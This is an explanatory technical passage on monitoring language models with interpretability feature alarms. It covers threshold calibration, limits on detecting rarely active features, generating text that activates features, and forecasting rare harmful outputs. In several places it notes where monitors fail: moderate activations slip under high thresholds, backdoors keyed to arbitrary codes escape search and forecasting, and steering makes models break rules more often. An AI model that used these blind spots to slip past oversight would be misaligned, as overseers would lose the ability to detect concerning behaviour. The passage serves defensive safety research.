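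The cases are good evidence that feature alarms can find behaviour worth investigating. The need for filtering shows that even at very high activations, the concept in a label can be present without the behaviour reviewers are looking for. A percentile threshold controls only how many transcripts reviewers have to read, and does not measure how many concerning transcripts fall below it. On text like the calibration set, each feature flags about 1 percent of transcripts, whether one in ten or one in a million is concerning. With 20 independent features, about 18 percent of transcripts would have at least one flag.

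In the same system card, Anthropic reports steering the model with features linked to rule-breaking, such as one for unsafe and risky code. In some settings, moderate steering made the bad behaviour more common, while stronger steering made the model refuse. Anthropic interprets this as a low activation evoking the idea of the behaviour and a high one also evoking the sense that it is wrong. If so, moderate activations might be more worrying than very strong ones, and an alarm with a high threshold would miss them. However, steering adds the same direction at every token, which may not resemble the feature's natural activity.

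Developers don't always prioritize avoiding false alarms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company gave Fable's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was more capable than its predecessors, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

### Checking an alarm at its threshold

Before relying on a feature alarm, a developer needs to know its specificity and sensitivity at the threshold it will use. Specificity depends on how common the concept is, as well as on the feature. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of texts that contain the concept, then

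$$\text{specificity}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

For the invented unit with a threshold of 2, *s* is 100 percent and *f* is 5 percent. Its specificity is 95 percent in a test with equal numbers of A tokens and other tokens, but only 2.2 percent in the original million tokens, where about one token in 900 is A. Many of the tests described earlier use equal numbers of active and inactive examples, so a developer can't directly use their scores as the specificity of an alarm in use.

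The check itself takes a few steps:

1. Fix the threshold and the pooling method, since a different choice of either makes a different alarm.
2. Run the alarm on text from actual use and read a random sample of what it flags. The share that contains the concept is the specificity.
3. Collect examples of the concept without using the feature, and include faint ones. The share that sets off the alarm is the sensitivity.
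4. Repeat the check when the language, length or subject of the text changes.

The second step is usually easier. Of 50 alarms from the invented unit at a threshold of 2, only about one would be genuine, so a reader would notice the problem within minutes. Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes more work, because the developer would need about 30,000 ordinary texts without a false alarm.

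For the third step, developers need examples from a source other than the texts the alarm has flagged, such as user reports, a keyword search or a separate classifier. Every flagged example has already set off the alarm, so using only those would make the sensitivity appear to be 100 percent. Developers should also count faint and clear examples separately. At a threshold of 5, the invented unit's overall sensitivity is 91 percent, but it catches none of the faint cases.

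The Gemini results show why the last step matters. The 20-head maximum probe had a false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent on ordinary short prompts, which might have seemed acceptable, but 82 percent on ordinary long prompts at the same threshold. Similarly, an alarm based on the "living room" feature could pass a thorough check in English and still miss every mention in French.

A feature can pass all these checks even if its label is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a developer who searched the labels for "Italy" would not have found it.

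## Monitors that must catch rare activations

Checking a monitor's alarm requires examples of the unit activating, and a rarely active unit may have very few. One Arabic-language feature in GPT-2 is active on 0.014 percent of the tokens used for its public Neuronpedia dashboard, or about 440 tokens. A feature a hundred times rarer would be active on about four, counting both strong and weak activations.

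If concept A in the invented two-concept unit appeared once in ten million tokens instead of once in a thousand, a sample of a million tokens would contain no A nine times out of ten. In those samples, the top 20 examples would all be B, with activations of about 6 or 7, and a labelling model would call the unit "B". A model that processes a billion tokens a day would still encounter A about 100 times a day, with activations around 10.

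### What an empty search rules out

The dashboard draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. If a unit is never active in *n* independent samples, the highest rate *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent level is the one that would leave the search empty 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the tokens were independent, a search that found no activations would put the upper bound on the activation rate at about 1 in a million. At a billion tokens a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 active tokens a day.

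But tokens from the same prompt are not independent, because a text that mentions a subject once usually mentions it again. If each prompt counts as one sample, *n* is 24,576 and the limit is about 1 in 8,000 prompts. A billion tokens make up 7.8 million such prompts, so about 950 of them could activate the unit every day. With 20 active tokens in each, the unit would be active on one token in 53,000, far more often than one in a million.

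A feature that Paulo and colleagues never saw active in 10 million tokens could still be active up to 300 times a day at this volume, even if the tokens were independent. Lowering that limit to once a day would take a sample of 3 billion independent tokens. The limit also holds only for text like the sample, and a unit's examples can change a lot with the corpus, as they did for the BERT neurons.

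### A maximum that keeps rising

Researchers call an activation weak by comparing it with the unit's maximum, but they know only the highest value they have seen. If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the highest of 25 activations averages 3.8 and falls between 2.2 and 6.2 nine times out of ten. With a thousand times as much text, the highest value averages 10.7. An activation of 3 is therefore 79 percent of the average maximum in the smaller sample but only 28 percent in the larger one.

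Ignoring activations below half the maximum, for example, would therefore set the cutoff at 1.9 in the small sample and keep 15 percent of activations. In the large sample, it would set the cutoff at about 5.4 and keep less than half a percent. A fixed activation value is a safer alarm threshold for a rare unit than a share of the observed maximum.

Observed maxima can also underestimate how strongly more common features can activate. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction (*Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, 2026). In a test on 512 features of an autoencoder for Qwen3.6-27B, the best of 64 generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in 10 million tokens of web text 46 percent of the time.

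### Do rare features affect the output?

If rare features had no effect on the model, developers could ignore many of them. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compared how often features are active with how much they affect the output, using 20 autoencoders of four designs. They estimated the effect of feature *i* as

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,f_i(x)\right|\,\right]$$

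where 𝓛 measures the change in the model's predictions. The slope times the activation approximates how much the feature changes them. They counted the highest-scoring features as causal.

In three designs (standard ReLU, gated and p-anneal autoencoders), rarely active features were more likely to be causal, with rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.70. This held even though the score is an average to which texts where a feature is inactive add zero. A feature active on one token in 10,000 needs an effect 100 times as large, when active, to get the same score as a feature active on one in 100.

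TopK autoencoders showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute this to the TopK cutoff, because features with larger typical values survive it more often and also get higher scores. Across all 20 autoencoders the correlation was +0.24, below the criterion of 0.70 they had set in advance.

The scores are approximate. For 1,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the effect of swapping in activations from another input, but only 0.36 with the effect of setting features to zero. The main corpus was small, with 200 prompts of at most 512 tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in it, so the results are better evidence about moderately rare features than about the rarest. A feature with a low average effect can still matter, because a monitor may exist to catch the single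 request on which that feature is active.

### Writing text that activates a feature

Instead of waiting for a rare feature to become active, researchers can look for text that activates it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and inserted the direction they wanted to explain into its internal state. They first trained the copy on pairs of directions and matching texts, then used reinforcement learning, in which the copy wrote texts and got a higher reward for better matches. The reward for text *x* and direction **v** was essentially

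$$s(\mathbf{v},x)=\max_t\,\cos\big(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{h}_t(x)\big)$$

where **h**ₜ is the original model's internal state at token *t*. Running the finished text through the original model shows whether it really activates the feature, so this step doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

The 512 test features came in four groups of 128, according to how often they were active in the corpus:

| Features | Activated by one text | By the best of 8 | By the best of 64 | Best of 64 relative to corpus maximum (median) |
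|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 50% | 62% | 76% | 0.37 |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 99% | 1.04 |
| Third quarter | 97% | 98% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Most common quarter | 93% | 98% | 100% | 1.01 |

The method works least well for features that rarely activate. For the rarest quarter of features, the best of 64 texts typically reached only about a third of the corpus maximum. Results were worse for an autoencoder with 2 million features, where the best of eight texts activated features in the rarest group only 18 percent of the time. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that its features are narrower. The method's failure to activate a feature is therefore not evidence that nothing can activate it.

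The method failed on 29 percent of features for lists and tables but only 0.1 percent of those for topics. It also had trouble with some backdoors, hidden behaviours that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained into the model to appear after a particular trigger. When they gave the generator the direction that detects the trigger, 69 percent of its texts named the trigger if it was an ordinary word such as "Norway", compared with 49 percent of the best passages from a search of 320 million tokens. If the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the generated texts named it, compared with 5 percent of the passages. A small corpus would also miss this sort of arbitrary code. They chose the sign of each direction already knowing the answer, so the rates for backdoors are upper limits.

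Generated examples have largely the same problem as top examples, because the reward favours the strongest possible match. They also tend to resemble one another. By a standard measure of diversity, eight generated texts were equivalent to about 2.2 distinct ones, compared with 2.9 for eight from the corpus.

The labels are worse as a result. A language model wrote two labels for each feature, one from 16 generated texts and one from the feature's 16 strongest corpus examples. Using the labels from generated texts, 38 percent of new activating texts from the corpus were recognised, compared with 71 percent using the labels from corpus examples. Choosing more varied generated texts hardly helped. The test favours corpus examples because it uses the same kind of text, but the gap is large.

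In the lowest quarter of the activation range, labels based on the strongest corpus examples matched only 37 percent of activating texts, and labels based on generated examples matched about 10 percent. Generated text can supply strong examples that a corpus lacks, but it doesn't make labels more reliable for weak activations.

One remedy would be to reward the generator for reaching a chosen activation, such as a fifth of the observed maximum, much as Zhou and colleagues generated images at several activation levels. But texts made this way would show only what can produce a weak activation, not what usually does.

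### Reading a feature's weights

A feature's weights are available even if nobody has seen it active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare them with the vectors that the language model uses for each token in its vocabulary:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{in}}=\mathbf{w}_{\text{enc}}W_E^{\mathsf T},\qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{dec}})\,W_U$$

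The first list scores each input token by how well it matches the direction the encoder reads. The second scores each output token by how strongly the feature promotes it. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the highest-scoring output tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so its function is fairly clear without any example texts.

Most features are less clear. Liu and Deng tested whether a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed all three tests for output tokens. The share depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median of one layer. Some features that fail may still matter, because they direct the next layer's attention instead of promoting particular words.

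A feature's weights are the same at every activation level, so a feature that directly promotes words about cold does so whether it is weakly or strongly active. This is an advantage over labels from top examples. But the weights don't show which contexts produce a weak activation, because the encoder's input is an internal state that earlier layers have built from the whole text. A list of the ten most promoted tokens is also a list of top examples, and a second group of words could appear further down. Researchers can examine the entire ranking, though, because the vocabulary is finite, unlike a corpus.

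To check the output side, Liu and Deng set features to zero and measured the effect on the score of the token each one promoted most. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, the effect was larger than that of removing a comparable feature that had failed the tests. They ran the check on each feature's most activating prompt, so it doesn't cover weak activations, and nobody could run it on a feature that has never been active.

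### Estimating the chance of an unseen output

Sometimes a developer needs to know how often something will happen more than what a unit means. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small model would output a particular token. They established the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, from 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one case by chance.

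The more successful approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects for the search making them more common. If an input normally has a 1 in a million chance of appearing but a 1 in 10 chance during the search, each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of a case. In principle, the estimate is accurate on average, but the search has to find some cases.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal states. One version splits each recorded state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the parts are independent, but the method only guarantees that they are uncorrelated. A simpler version assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. It did little better than guessing the same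 probability for every token.

The probability of a rare event depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's tail. If the target token wins only when its score gap is at least five standard deviations above average, a normal distribution gives it a 1 in 3.5 million chance. A double exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 1 in 2,400. The two distributions are hard to tell apart from samples near the average.

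In a follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining the states overestimated their probability. Wu and Hilton had adjusted zero estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of 1 in a million. The method assumes a distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Its estimates were generally closer to the truth, but the overestimates from recombining states were preferable when missing a risk was much worse than a false alarm.

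Both studies used models with at most four layers, single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently. The same calculation could in principle estimate how often a unit exceeds an alarm's threshold, but neither study tested this.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models and whole behaviours, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each query, they measured the probability *p* that the model would show the behaviour, and converted it to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). They assumed that among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score follows

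$$\log P(\psi_i>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10,000, the line predicts about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. For misuse, 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested increases in the number of queries of at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that later queries would resemble the earlier ones. Chance can also noticeably affect a line fitted to only ten scores.

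Top examples suit this purpose because the forecast concerns even more extreme cases, but the forecast works only if those cases continue the same trend. A backdoor that responds to one three-digit code might leave the probability near zero for every other query, so the ten highest scores would not help predict what happens when someone enters the code.
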